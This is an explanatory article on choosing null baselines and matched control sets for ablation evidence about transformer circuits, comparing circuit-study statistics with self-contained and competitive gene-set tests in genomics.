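# Choosing null baselines for ablation evidence about model circuits

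## What an ablation experiment shows and why it needs a baseline

An ablation experiment disables part of a neural network and measures how the network's performance changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the internal computations behind a model's behaviour, use these experiments to support claims that particular components carry out a particular task. Suppose a language model's accuracy on a task falls from 90% to 70% when a researcher disables five of its attention heads. The intervention did cause the 20-point drop, but the drop by itself cannot show that these five heads matter for the task, because disabling five others might have done the same. The five heads are unusual if disabling most other groups of five lowers accuracy by only one point, but the result shows very little about them if most groups produce a drop of 18 points. As Huang (2026)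 puts it in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, an ablation result is "not self-certifying".

### Transformers as graphs

Most research on circuits concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the model's layers as connected by a shared channel called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vectors and the outputs of all earlier layers.

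Attention heads move information between tokens. For example, a head processing the last word of a sentence can copy in information about the first word. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks consist of many simple units called neurons and process each token's vector separately. The heads in a layer run in parallel and add their outputs independently, so it makes sense to disable one and leave the others in its layer running. GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model, has 144 heads, with 12 in each of its 12 layers.

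Because every output stays in the sum, a head in layer 2 can affect a head in layer 9 directly. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) therefore represents the model as a graph. Its nodes are the heads and MLP blocks, and an edge connects one node to another if the second uses the first's output. A circuit is a small part of this graph that supposedly carries out one task. One of the paper's tasks is to continue a sentence saying that a war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19–, where any two digits above 73 make sense. Anyone who proposes a circuit for this task is claiming that a few particular heads and blocks, with the connections between them, detect the 73 and favour larger numbers.

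Researchers choose how finely to divide a model's graph into nodes. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) study models with between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks, but hundreds of thousands of nodes if each neuron counts separately. "Component" here means any unit that a researcher can disable on its own.

### Removing a circuit and keeping only a circuit

When researchers disable a component, they have to replace its output with something, because later components still need an input. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over some set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on a different prompt. To use resample ablation in the war example, a researcher can run the model on the same sentence with 1901 in place of 1973, store the component's output, and insert it into the run on the original sentence.

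Zero is an arbitrary value, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes, even though it looks neutral. Averages and resampled outputs keep the model closer to its usual activations (the numbers that its components produce as it runs). They also delete less, because they remove only the information that varies between prompts and keep what all the prompts share, such as the fact that a year should come next. The size of a measured effect can depend heavily on the choice of replacement.

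Researchers build two tests on ablation. The necessity test disables the circuit, leaves the rest of the model running, and looks for damage. The sufficiency test disables everything outside the circuit and asks whether the remainder still behaves like the full model. Faithfulness measures how well it does so. In one version from Shi and colleagues, with M for the model, C for the circuit and s for the score on an example with input x and answer y,

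F(M, C) = average over examples of | s(M(x), y) − s(C(x), y) |

A perfectly faithful circuit scores zero. Other studies report the share of the model's performance that the circuit recovers, where higher is better.

The two tests can give different results. If a network contains two copies of the same mechanism, either copy is sufficient, so neither is necessary. A component that prepares the input for every later computation is necessary for every task but isn't sufficient for any of them.

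### Why an irrelevant set can do damage

As Li and Subramani point out, removing any set of components reduces the network's capacity, so some loss of accuracy is expected even when the set has nothing to do with the task. The loss grows with the size of the set. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) ranks the heads of vision-language models by their apparent importance for judging directions between objects, then repeats the ablations with random rankings. In one model, InternVL, ablating the 12 top-ranked heads had a drastic effect, while ablating 12 random heads did not. When many heads were ablated, behaviour collapsed under the random rankings too. A necessity result for a large circuit therefore means little unless it is compared with the effect of removing an equally large set of other components. Sufficiency tests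 need the same comparison, because the random circuits in these experiments produced sufficiency curves similar to those of the selected ones.

The value that replaces a component's output can also cause damage. Every component reads from the same residual stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes how zeroing an irrelevant component may therefore push later, relevant ones into a range of activations that never occurred in training. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the harm into "deletion" and "spoofing". Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm from false information that the substitute value inserts. Later components may treat the input as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that makes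 no sense.

To separate deletion from spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement for each component that does the least damage. A constant contains no information about the particular input, so deletion is already complete. Any further damage from another substitute that also contains no information about the input must be spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small with a task in which the model completes a sentence with the right person's name. For the median component, the best constant caused 11.1% of the damage caused by zero ablation, 33.0% of that caused by mean ablation, and 17.7% of that caused by resample ablation. So for a typical component, about nine tenths of the damage from zeroing it did not come from losing the information it carried.

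Some components do work that every task relies on. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports an experiment on a transformer with 16 heads in its first layer. Ablating all 16 cut accuracy on the task under study from 0.843 to 0.129, but it also raised the model's loss on ordinary text (its prediction error, where lower is better) from 1.706 to 3.963. The ablation damaged the model in general, so the drop in accuracy is not strong evidence that these heads are specific to the task. Subtler cases are common. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks and found that circuits of heads and MLP blocks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks whatever the task. Ruling out this problem requires a comparison between tasks. A comparison with random components is not enough, because widely shared components may well matter more than random ones.

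### Why a relevant set can do little

Ablation can also understate how much a component contributes, because other parts of the model may compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this self-repair for single heads. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds directly to the model's score for the correct next token. If nothing downstream changed, removing the head would lower the score by that amount. Self-repair is the actual change in the score minus the change in the direct effect. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, so later parts of the model have made up 0.3.

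Part of this repair needs no backup mechanism, because transformers rescale the residual stream before computing the output, in effect dividing it by its own size. Removing a head often shrinks the stream, which reduces the divisor and increases the contributions of all the other components. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this step. They also found that self-repair is incomplete and varies greatly from token to token, so no fixed correction factor will undo it. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original effect, and the model did better without the head.

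Ablating components one at a time is especially prone to this error. In the *Spectral Probe-Circuits* experiment, the claim concerned a target set of four first-layer heads. Ablating them singly lowered accuracy by 0.012, 0.036, 0.071 and 0.247, which adds up to 0.366, but ablating them together lowered it by 0.692. Heads that are partly redundant would produce this pattern, though other interactions could too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats such redundancy as a basic difficulty for causal methods, because a network may contain several pathways that are each enough to produce the behaviour. A small drop from ablating one component is therefore weak evidence that the component is irrelevant.

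### What a null baseline adds

A null baseline is the distribution of results to expect if the claim about the target set were false. Researchers usually get one by ablating many control sets, which are groups of components used only for comparison. They draw these sets from a collection called the pool.

Suppose the five heads from the beginning belong to GPT-2 small. The other 139 heads form the pool, and the researcher draws 99 random control sets of five. The controls lower accuracy by 4 points on average, and two of them lower it by at least as much as the target set's 20 points. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis (here, that the five heads are no different from a random five) were true. A common estimate counts the target set along with the controls, which gives (2 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.03. The effect size is how much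 more the target set lowered accuracy than the controls did on average, here 20 − 4 = 16 points. If the controls had lowered accuracy by 17 points on average, and 38 of them had lowered it by 20 or more, the same 20-point drop would have given a p-value of 0.39 and an effect size of 3 points.

Both numbers are needed. If all 99 controls fell between 17 and 19 points, the p-value would be 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 controls, even though ablating the five heads reduced accuracy only slightly more than ablating the controls. Li and Subramani define necessity as the extra accuracy lost relative to a random control set, divided by the intact model's accuracy. In the first version of the example, that is 16 / 90, or 0.18.

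Huang's experiment had this form. The task was to copy a word from earlier in the prompt, and Huang measured how much ablation lowered the log-probability of the right answer. Huang picked the five heads of GPT-2 small with the largest effects on half of the examples and tested them on the held-out half. Their average effect there was 0.412, which corresponds to cutting the probability of the right answer by about a third. For 1,000 random draws of five heads, the mean was 0.029 and no draw reached 0.412, so the p-value was 0.001. Because Huang ablated each head separately and averaged the effects, the result shows that these heads are individually unusual, but it doesn't show what removing all five at once would do.

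A few controls can be convincing when the gap between their results and the circuit's is wide enough. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* compares its four heads with just two control sets. Ablating the four heads reduced accuracy from 0.843 to 0.151, while ablating a control set of the same size left it at 0.847 and ablating a random set from the same layer left it at 0.831. The argument is still good, but it rests entirely on the size of the effect, because two controls can never give a p-value below one third.

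Control sets show whether the target set is special within the network, but not whether the method that found it would have found something equally impressive in a network that lacks the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis detected apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish. The paper collects reports of interpretability methods, including circuit discovery, that return plausible explanations for networks with random weights. A baseline for the method has to repeat the whole search on such a network, or on something else that lacks the mechanism.

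In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), an early example of a careful comparison, Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. The networks learned to represent numbers as rotations, and the main network relied on five "key frequencies" out of a possible 56. They removed each of the 56 in turn from the network's final output. Removing any of the five raised the loss sharply, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm. When they removed everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. Because they tested every frequency, they didn't need random draws or a p-value. The intervention was also unusually clean, because no later part of the network could compensate for the change or be disrupted by it.

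Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, ran a similar check with random draws on networks that add modulo 31 and have 15 frequencies. They removed frequencies from the input weights, so the rest of the network had to work with those that remained. In the networks with standard training, removing the four strongest frequencies left an accuracy of 0.44. Removing four at random left 0.83, well below the near-perfect accuracy of the intact networks, and removing eight at random did as much damage as removing the top four. But the random draws could include the strongest frequencies. About three quarters of all random sets of four contain at least one of the top four, so the 0.83 reflects the loss of both important and unimportant frequencies. Drawing only from the other eleven would probably have shown a wider gap between random removal and removal of the top four.

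## Stating the null hypothesis

A researcher who says that a circuit matters for a task could mean several things. In the earlier example of five heads whose ablation lowers accuracy by 20 points, the researcher may mean only that ablating them does some harm. A stronger claim is that it does more harm than ablating five other heads, or that it harms this task more than other tasks. The researcher may also mean that the search that picked out these heads found more than it would have in a network without the mechanism. Each claim has its own null hypothesis, which needs its own baseline.

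| Null hypothesis | Baseline | What rejecting it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained: ablating the target set has no effect | The intact model | The set contributes something to the task |
| Competitive: ablating the target set has no more effect than ablating comparable sets | Control sets, ablated on the same prompts | The set contributes unusually much |
| No specificity: ablating the target set harms this task no more than others | The same ablation on other tasks | The set's contribution is specific to the task |
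| Selection-matched: the effect is no larger than the search would find without the mechanism | The whole search, repeated where the mechanism is absent | The effect is not just a product of searching |

An experiment can refute one of these hypotheses without refuting the others. If ablating five random heads lowers the score by 17 points on average, the self-contained null is false for the target set, but the competitive null may well be true. Ablating heads that every task relies on can refute both nulls without harming the task under study more than it harms other tasks. A researcher who tries thousands of sets on a handful of prompts will also find one that, by luck, has a larger effect than random controls on those prompts. The selection-matched null accounts for this search.

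The self-contained and competitive nulls are the easiest to confuse. Their names come from genomics, where statisticians have argued over the two nulls since the 2000s.

### Two null hypotheses for gene sets

A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes at once in a tissue sample. Researchers compare samples from groups such as patients and healthy people to find the genes that respond, meaning those whose average activity differs between the groups. A long list of these genes is hard to interpret, so researchers often test whole sets of genes that share a known function. *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets* (Goeman and Bühlmann, 2007) sorts the many available tests by their null hypothesis and by the unit they treat as randomly sampled.

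For a gene set G, the two null hypotheses are:

- self-contained: no gene in G responds;
- competitive: the genes in G respond at most as often as the genes outside G.

If no gene in G responds, both null hypotheses are true. If 30% of genes respond both inside and outside G, only the competitive null is true. The self-contained null is therefore easier to refute, and a test of it almost always has more power. A self-contained test agrees with an ordinary single-gene test when G contains one gene, and it works for the set of all genes, where a competitive test has no genes left for comparison. Goeman and Bühlmann describe the competitive test as giving up some power to make a stronger statement.

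The most popular competitive method starts by marking every gene that passes some cut-off, such as p < 0.05 in a test of that gene alone. If 500 of 10,000 genes pass, a random set of 100 would contain about five of them. If G has 100 genes and 12 of them pass, the method calculates the probability that a random draw of 100 genes would contain 12 or more that pass. This p-value is about 0.004. The method is a form of gene sampling, which treats the genes as independent draws from an urn.

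Subject sampling instead shuffles the labels "patient" and "healthy" among the people and recalculates everything. Each person's measurements stay together, so genes that rise and fall together still do so in the shuffled data.

A p-value describes what would happen in imaginary repetitions of an experiment, and the sampling unit determines what those repetitions change. Subject sampling uses new people and the same genes, as a real repeat of a medical experiment would, while gene sampling uses new genes and the same people. Goeman and Bühlmann illustrate the problem with iGA, a gene-sampling method whose developers had claimed that it could give statistically meaningful results without any replication. The claim is correct in the urn model, where a small p-value shows that the genes in the set differ unusually strongly between the two samples tested, but this provides no information about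 other pairs of samples.

### Why correlated genes cause false alarms

Genes with a shared function tend to rise and fall in activity together. If the patients in a small study happen to have high activity in one of these genes, they will probably have it in the others too. Many genes in the set can then pass the cut-off even though the disease affects none of them. The urn model treats each of these genes as a separate coincidence when there was only one.

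The size of the error follows from the variance of an average. Take m gene statistics, each with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. Their average has variance

(1/m²) × [mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the genes were independent, the variance would be σ²/m. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Barry, Nobel and Wright derived this factor in *A statistical framework for testing functional categories in microarray data* (2008), as an approximation for tests that compare a gene set with all the other genes, when the set is a small fraction of all the genes.

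For 100 genes with a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the standard deviation is √5.95 = 2.44 times as large as the test assumes. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null when the average lies more than 1.96 assumed standard deviations from its expected value, which is only 1.96 / 2.44 = 0.80 true standard deviations. Chance alone produces a deviation at least that large 42% of the time. Wu and Smyth (2012), in *Camera*, simulated this case with no gene responding and ran four existing tests that assume independent genes. At the 5% level, the tests rejected the true null in 37% to 42% of the simulated datasets.

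Goeman and Bühlmann's own simulation used 10,000 genes in 100 sets of 100, measured in two groups of ten people. Again no gene responded. They varied the correlation within each set and recorded how often the urn calculation rejected the null.

| Correlation within the set | Rejections at the 0.05 level | Rejections at the 0.001 level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 0.00058 |
| 0.3 | 0.058 | 0.0070 |
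| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.049 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.097 |

Small correlations did less harm here than in Wu and Smyth's simulation. One reason is that this method counts genes that pass a cut-off in either direction, which weakens the correlation between them, while the tests in the other simulation averaged signed values. The error was worst at strict thresholds. At a correlation of 0.5, the test rejected the null about twice as often as it should at the 0.05 level, but 49 times as often as it should at the 0.001 level. This affects researchers who test hundreds of sets most, because they rely on strict thresholds to control false positives.

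The same problem occurs in real data. Barry and colleagues randomly split 100 lung tumour samples into two equal groups 1,000 times, so any difference between the groups was due to chance. They tested 1,823 gene sets each time. At the 0.001 level, the tests that assumed independence rejected the null 13 to 25 times too often. After a standard correction for the number of tests, fewer than 5% of runs should have had any false positives, but 78% to 93% did.

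The factor can be very large for large sets. *Reduced Detection of Human Orphan Gene Transcripts in Disease Tissue* reports a set of 1,538 gene transcripts with an estimated correlation of 0.185, which gives a factor of 285. The set is therefore worth about five independent transcripts, although the paper notes that the correlation estimate may be too high.

Barry and colleagues explain that gene sampling is reasonable if one is willing to treat membership of the gene set as random. The null hypothesis is then that membership is unrelated to the data. But a set of correlated genes violates that hypothesis even if none of them responds to the disease, so a rejection may show only that the genes are correlated.

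### When every gene responds a little

Goeman and Bühlmann recommended self-contained tests with subject sampling, which give valid p-values when genes are correlated. But the self-contained null may be false for nearly every set. If 5% of genes respond, a random set of 50 contains at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. A test that rejects the null for nearly all such sets gives correct results, but they don't help a researcher choose among the sets.

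This happens in practice. Liu, Dinu and colleagues (2007), in *Comparative evaluation of gene-set analysis methods*, applied three self-contained tests to samples from two types of leukaemia. Every gene set they examined had a p-value below 0.001 on all three tests, which they thought was unlikely to have any biological significance. Geistlinger, Csaba and colleagues (2020), in *Toward a gold standard for benchmarking gene set enrichment analysis*, tested random gene sets on another comparison of the two leukaemias. On two of the self-contained tests, every random set of more than 50 genes was significant.

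The best-known demonstration comes from breast cancer research. Researchers would study a mechanism in animals or cell cultures, extract a signature (a set of genes whose activity reflects the mechanism), and show that it predicted how long patients survived. They took this as evidence that the mechanism mattered in human cancer. In *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) applied the same test to signatures unrelated to cancer, including one for the effect of laughter after a meal and one for the effect of social defeat on the brains of mice. Both were significantly associated with survival in a group of 295 patients.

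They then collected 47 published breast cancer signatures and compared each with 1,000 random signatures of the same size. Of the 47, 42 were significant against the null of no association with survival, but only 18 did better than 95% of the random signatures, and 11 did worse than the random median. (The paper's abstract lists 28 signatures as no better than random, but 47 minus 18 is 29.) Larger random signatures were more likely to predict survival. More than 90% of those with over 100 genes did so significantly, as did all 1,000 at each of the two largest sizes, 714 and 1,345 genes.

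Venet and colleagues traced the effect to cell division. Fast-dividing tumours are more dangerous, and 58% of the measured genes correlated with an index of cell division. Almost any large set of genes therefore contains information about how fast a tumour is growing. When they adjusted the data for the index, the published signatures lost most of their association with survival, though a few remained strongly predictive.

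*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* objects that the unrelated signatures had weak effects and that Venet and colleagues tested them on only one group of patients. It adds that a real signature specifies whether high activity is good or bad for the patient, while the random ones could count as successes in either direction. The point about direction is fair, but the original argument still fails. By the paper's own estimate, fixing the direction would cut the rate of chance associations to a half or a quarter. Venet and colleagues found that 77% of random signatures, matched in size to those in a large database, were significant at the 0.05 level, and a quarter of that is still 19%. They also repeated the comparison of the 47 published signatures with random ones on a second group of patients and with a second measure of outcome. In every comparison,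 between 29% and 40% of the published signatures beat the best 5% of random ones.

### Attempts to combine the two approaches

To get the advantages of both approaches, some methods compare the set with the other genes but calculate the p-value by shuffling people. Gene set enrichment analysis (GSEA), a popular method, works this way. Shuffling people protects the test against correlation between genes, but it also breaks every gene's link with the disease. The null hypothesis then becomes that no gene responds, inside or outside the set, so a response in genes outside the set can make it false. Barry and colleagues proposed a broader null, under which genes may respond to different degrees as long as the mix of strong and weak responses is the same inside and outside the set. They tested it by resampling people from the original data without shuffling their labels.

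Wu and Smyth kept the competitive null and corrected the variance instead. Their method, CAMERA, estimates the correlation ρ within a set of m genes from the variation that remains after subtracting group averages, then multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. In their simulation, it rejected a true null 4.8% of the time at the 5% level. The correction can reduce power. *Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias* describes seven datasets in which an uncorrected test detected both a real effect and a false one caused by differences in gene length. CAMERA removed the false result in all seven but missed the real one in two.

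Ebrahimpoor, Spitali and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous enrichment analysis of all possible gene-sets*, placed both nulls on one scale. Let π(S) be the proportion of genes in the set S that respond. Their null hypothesis is

π(S) ≤ c

Setting c to zero gives the self-contained null, and setting it to the proportion among all genes gives the competitive null. The competitive null originally compared S with the genes outside it, but the overall proportion is a weighted average of the proportions inside and outside S, so π(S) exceeds the overall proportion exactly when it exceeds the proportion outside S. The method also gives a lower bound on π(S) and remains valid if the researcher chooses S and c after seeing the data. Its weakness is that the competitive version has to estimate the overall proportion, which is unknown.

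In muscle tissue from mice with a form of muscular dystrophy, an estimated 23.5% of all genes responded. By the self-contained test, 169 of 209 gene sets in one database contained at least one responding gene, but only 11 had a significantly higher proportion of responding genes than the overall 23.5%.

Comparisons of competitive and self-contained tests have reached opposite conclusions. Rahmatallah, Emmert-Streib and Glazko (2015), in *Gene set analysis approaches for RNA-seq data*, found that competitive tests had less power and performed worse on varied samples, which made their results hard to reproduce. Geistlinger and colleagues ran ten methods on 57 human disease datasets and found that competitive tests ranked the sets most relevant to each disease higher. The studies measured different things. A self-contained test can detect an effect reliably across samples and still do little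 to separate the important sets from the rest. The second comparison may also favour competitive tests somewhat, because its measure of relevance draws partly on the published literature, where those tests are the most common.

### From genes and people to components and prompts

In a circuit study, components correspond to genes and prompts to people. Resampling prompts shows whether an effect is stable, meaning it would probably recur on new prompts of the same kind. Resampling components shows whether the effect is unusual for a set of that kind in this network. Huang's p-value came from random draws of heads, so it measures how unusual the effect is. Testing the heads on held-out examples checked whether the effect was stable.

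A test that resamples only prompts will eventually find any non-zero effect significant. Let d be the average effect of an ablation, s the standard deviation of the effect across prompts, and n the number of independent prompts. The usual test statistic is

z = d√n / s

In Huang's experiment, ablating randomly chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.029 on average. Suppose an ablation has an effect of this size, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, and we test it against a null hypothesis of zero effect. With 100 prompts, z is 0.58 and the p-value is 0.56. With 1,000 prompts, the p-value is 0.07, and with 10,000, z is 5.8 and the p-value is below one in a hundred million, even though the effect is still no larger than the average for a randomly chosen head.

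The self-contained null is especially weak for neural networks, because ablating almost any component changes the output at least slightly. If the null is that ablation never changes the output, researchers can refute it with a single prompt by running it with and without the ablation and comparing the outputs exactly. They need statistics only for claims about the average effect over a wider population of prompts.

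One remedy is to replace zero with a larger threshold, like the c in Ebrahimpoor and colleagues' null. A researcher could choose in advance the smallest loss of accuracy that would matter and test whether the circuit's loss exceeds it. Using the control sets' average loss as the threshold would not make the test competitive, in the sense of showing that the circuit is unusual among such sets. In one version of the five-head example, the target set lowered accuracy by 20 points and the controls lowered it by 17 on average. If the difference between the target set's effect and the average control's has a standard deviation of 50 points across prompts, 10,000 prompts give a z of 6. Yet 38 of the 99 control sets lowered accuracy by 20 points or more. With enough prompts, every set that is truly above average will pass this test, and that may be about half of them. To show that a set is unusual,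 the researcher has to compare it with the whole spread of the controls.

Resampling components has the opposite weakness. A researcher could ablate a target set and 999 control sets on a single prompt and get a p-value of 0.001 if the target set did the most damage. As with iGA, the result would be correct for that prompt but might not hold for the next one. Drawing more control sets would make the estimate of the target set's rank more precise but add no evidence about other prompts. Because researchers choose circuits deliberately, the p-value is best read as a rank, the share of comparable sets in this network that do at least as much damage. Neither kind of resampling shows whether a network trained from a different random start would contain the same circuit, which would require a sample of networks.

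Prompts can be correlated too, because researchers often generate them by filling a few templates with different names or numbers. Suppose that 1,000 prompts come from ten templates, 100 from each, and that the effects on any two prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.05. The variance factor is again 5.95, so the 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 168 independent ones.

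### Where the analogy breaks down

Gene-set tests usually combine separate measurements of each gene, but an ablation can remove a group of components at once, so the result includes any interactions between them. In the *Spectral Probe-Circuits* experiment, ablating four heads together did almost twice as much damage as the sum of their separate losses. The variance factor for a sum or an average does not describe this joint effect. The researcher has to ablate each control set jointly too, so that the result includes its interactions.

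The factor does apply when a researcher ablates components one at a time and averages the results, as Huang did. If the components' effects are positively correlated across prompts, the average is noisier than it would be if they were independent. With a correlation of 0.05, the factor is only 1.2 for five heads but 51 for 1,000 neurons. Even then, more prompts reduce the noise, and prompts are much easier to obtain than patients. Goeman and Bühlmann simulated experiments with 20 people and no real effects, so every effect their tests detected was a false positive. A circuit study with thousands of varied prompts can measure most effects accurately, so correlation between components is much less likely to cause a false positive.

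Interactions also mean something different in the two fields. Correlated genes can make a set look important even when none of them responds to the disease. In a model, removing interacting components together does real damage, and a claim about a circuit often includes the claim that its components work together. But the damage may not be specific to the circuit's task if the components work together on something that every task needs.

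The other difference is that ablation is an intervention, so when accuracy falls after an ablation, the ablation caused the fall. The breast cancer signatures could predict survival without influencing it, because cell division affected both. But ablation results, like the signatures, still need to be compared with random sets, because ablating an arbitrary set also causes damage.

A competitive test can also fail to reject the null for a circuit that the task needs, because the result depends on the rest of the network as well as on the target set. In a small transformer trained on a single task, most heads may contribute to that task, so ablating a set that is necessary for good performance may do no more damage than ablating the comparison sets. Failing to reject the competitive null therefore means only that the experiment hasn't shown the target set to be unusual among the sets the researcher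 chose as comparable, not that the set is irrelevant.

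## Matching control sets on size, type and layer

The result of a competitive test depends on which sets the researcher treats as comparable. Ablating a target set may do more harm than ablating its controls just because the target set is larger, or because it lies in a part of the network where any ablation does a lot of harm. Matching rules out such explanations by using controls that share the relevant property with the target set.

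Researchers usually match control sets on size first, and sometimes on size alone. *Internal Validity*, a May 2026 online specification for evidence about circuits, sets two conditions for calling a circuit necessary. Ablating the circuit must remove more than 10% of the model's score on the task, and ablating a random set of equal size must remove less than 5%. The random set doesn't have to contain the same types of component or come from the same layers. The specification also doesn't define "size", which can mean several things.

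### What "the same size" can mean

The simplest measure of size is the number of components, but components differ greatly in how many weights they have. In GPT-2 small, an attention head has about 197,000 weights and an MLP block has about 4.7 million, 24 times as many. Counting edges gives another ranking. A head in the first layer feeds the MLP block in its own layer, all 143 heads and MLP blocks in later layers, and the model's final output, while a head in the last layer feeds only one MLP block and the output.

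| Component of GPT-2 small | Weights | Outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|
| Head in the first layer | 197,000 | 145 |
| Head in the last layer | 197,000 | 2 |
| MLP block in the first layer | 4.7 million | 144 |

Matching the number of weights doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set weights to zero and checked the models' responses for symptoms of aphasia, the language impairment that can follow brain damage. In one experiment they zeroed the key matrices, which help attention heads select the tokens to read from, in the first 13 layers of a small Gemma model. This removed 3.8 million weights and cut the average response to about a tenth of its normal length. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen weights left the length unchanged. The MLP gate matrices in those layers contain 103.5 million weights, and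 zeroing that many random weights didn't shorten the responses either.

The targeted lesion removes a whole matrix from every layer, while zeroing weights at random leaves most of each matrix in place. Roll and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing the same number of weights does not mean disturbing the model's function equally. A closer control would remove other whole matrices.

Components also differ in how often the model uses them. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied a model that replaces each MLP block with 64 smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to eight of them. They ranked the experts by their contribution while the model was learning to imitate people with aphasia, then disabled the top 2%, about 20 of 1,024. This produced a more systematic, aphasia-like decline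 than disabling the same number at random. But the average expert runs on only one token in eight, and the ranking probably favoured experts that run more often, because an expert gains no score from tokens that bypass it. Disabling experts at random may therefore have removed less computation.

Measuring the activation that an ablation removes would reveal this difference. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, did so for two small models that combine attention with cheaper alternatives. They calculated how far each layer moves the residual stream h, relative to the stream's own size:

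norm change = ‖h_after − h_before‖ / ‖h_before‖

Ablating layers with a larger norm change tended to do more damage, with a correlation of 0.55 in one model and 0.27 in the other. Norm change therefore accounts for about 30% of the variation in damage in the first model and 7% in the second, so it is a useful check but a poor substitute for the other measures.

Roll and colleagues paired each MLP lesion with an attention lesion in the same layer that changed the model's next-token predictions and final hidden state by a similar amount. Across 96 pairs, the median distance between the two lesions' symptom profiles was 27 percentage points, measured as the Euclidean distance between their symptom rates. Some of this distance must be noise. In a separate check with partial lesions, zeroing different random weights in the same matrix produced profiles 13.5 points apart on average, compared with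 17.3 for different matrices. Interpreting the 27-point figure would need its own null baseline, such as the distance between pairs of equally disruptive attention lesions.

### Gene length and background lists

Genomics researchers had a similar problem with size when they moved from microarrays to RNA sequencing, which counts fragments of RNA, called reads, from each gene. The expected number of reads is proportional to the gene's activity times its length. More reads make a change in activity easier to detect, so long genes pass the cut-off more often than short ones that respond just as strongly. The urn calculation assumes that every gene has the same chance of passing, so it makes sets of long genes look responsive.

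Young, Wakefield and colleagues (2010), in *Gene ontology analysis for RNA-seq*, corrected for this with a method called GOseq:

1. Identify the genes that pass the cut-off.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the data that gives a gene's chance of passing as a function of its length.
3. Draw random lists of genes, as long as the list that passed, using the curve to weight each gene's chance of selection. Count how many genes in each list belong to the set under test.

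The counts from many random lists form the null distribution. In data from prostate cancer cells treated with a hormone, correcting for gene length replaced 8 of the 25 top-ranked sets. The set "membrane" fell from 16th place to 702nd, while "translational elongation", whose genes are short, rose from 92nd to 8th. Young and colleagues also compared RNA sequencing with microarrays, which have no length bias, on the same liver and kidney samples. GOseq agreed with the microarrays better than the standard test did, but the evidence is modest (p = 0.067).

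Highly active genes also produce more reads, and correcting for the total number of reads changed more than half of the significant sets. Young and colleagues recommend always correcting for length, because its effect is an artefact of the measurement, but they say that whether to correct for activity depends on the research question. Researchers studying circuits face the same choice. The number of weights in a component is rarely part of the claim, but the size of its output may be part of how the circuit works, and matching controls on it could hide a real effect.

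The strength of a bias can vary too. *Functional Enrichment Analysis of Regulatory Elements* notes that newer read-counting software reduces the length bias. GOseq estimates the bias curve from each dataset, so it adapts to this change. Likewise, measuring how ablation damage varies with depth in the model under study is safer than borrowing the pattern from another model.

Comparing a gene set with a badly chosen background list of genes causes a similar error. *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis* describes an experiment on liver cells that detected only 15,635 of the 39,297 genes in its annotation list. Of the detected genes, 3,472 responded, which is 22% of the detected genes but only 9% of the full list. A set of 100 detected genes in which 22 respond is therefore average among detected genes, but it looks 2.5 times as responsive as the full list. In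 an example from *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis*, 207 pathways were significant against the detected genes, and using all annotated genes added 601 false positives.

A background can also be too narrow. *Scalable context-dependent single-cell eQTL mapping reveals disease-relevant regulatory variation beyond static models*, a study of gene regulation in immune cells, used all 16,636 genes it tested as its background. Using only the genes with significant results would have built their bias towards immune functions into the baseline and hidden any function they all shared.

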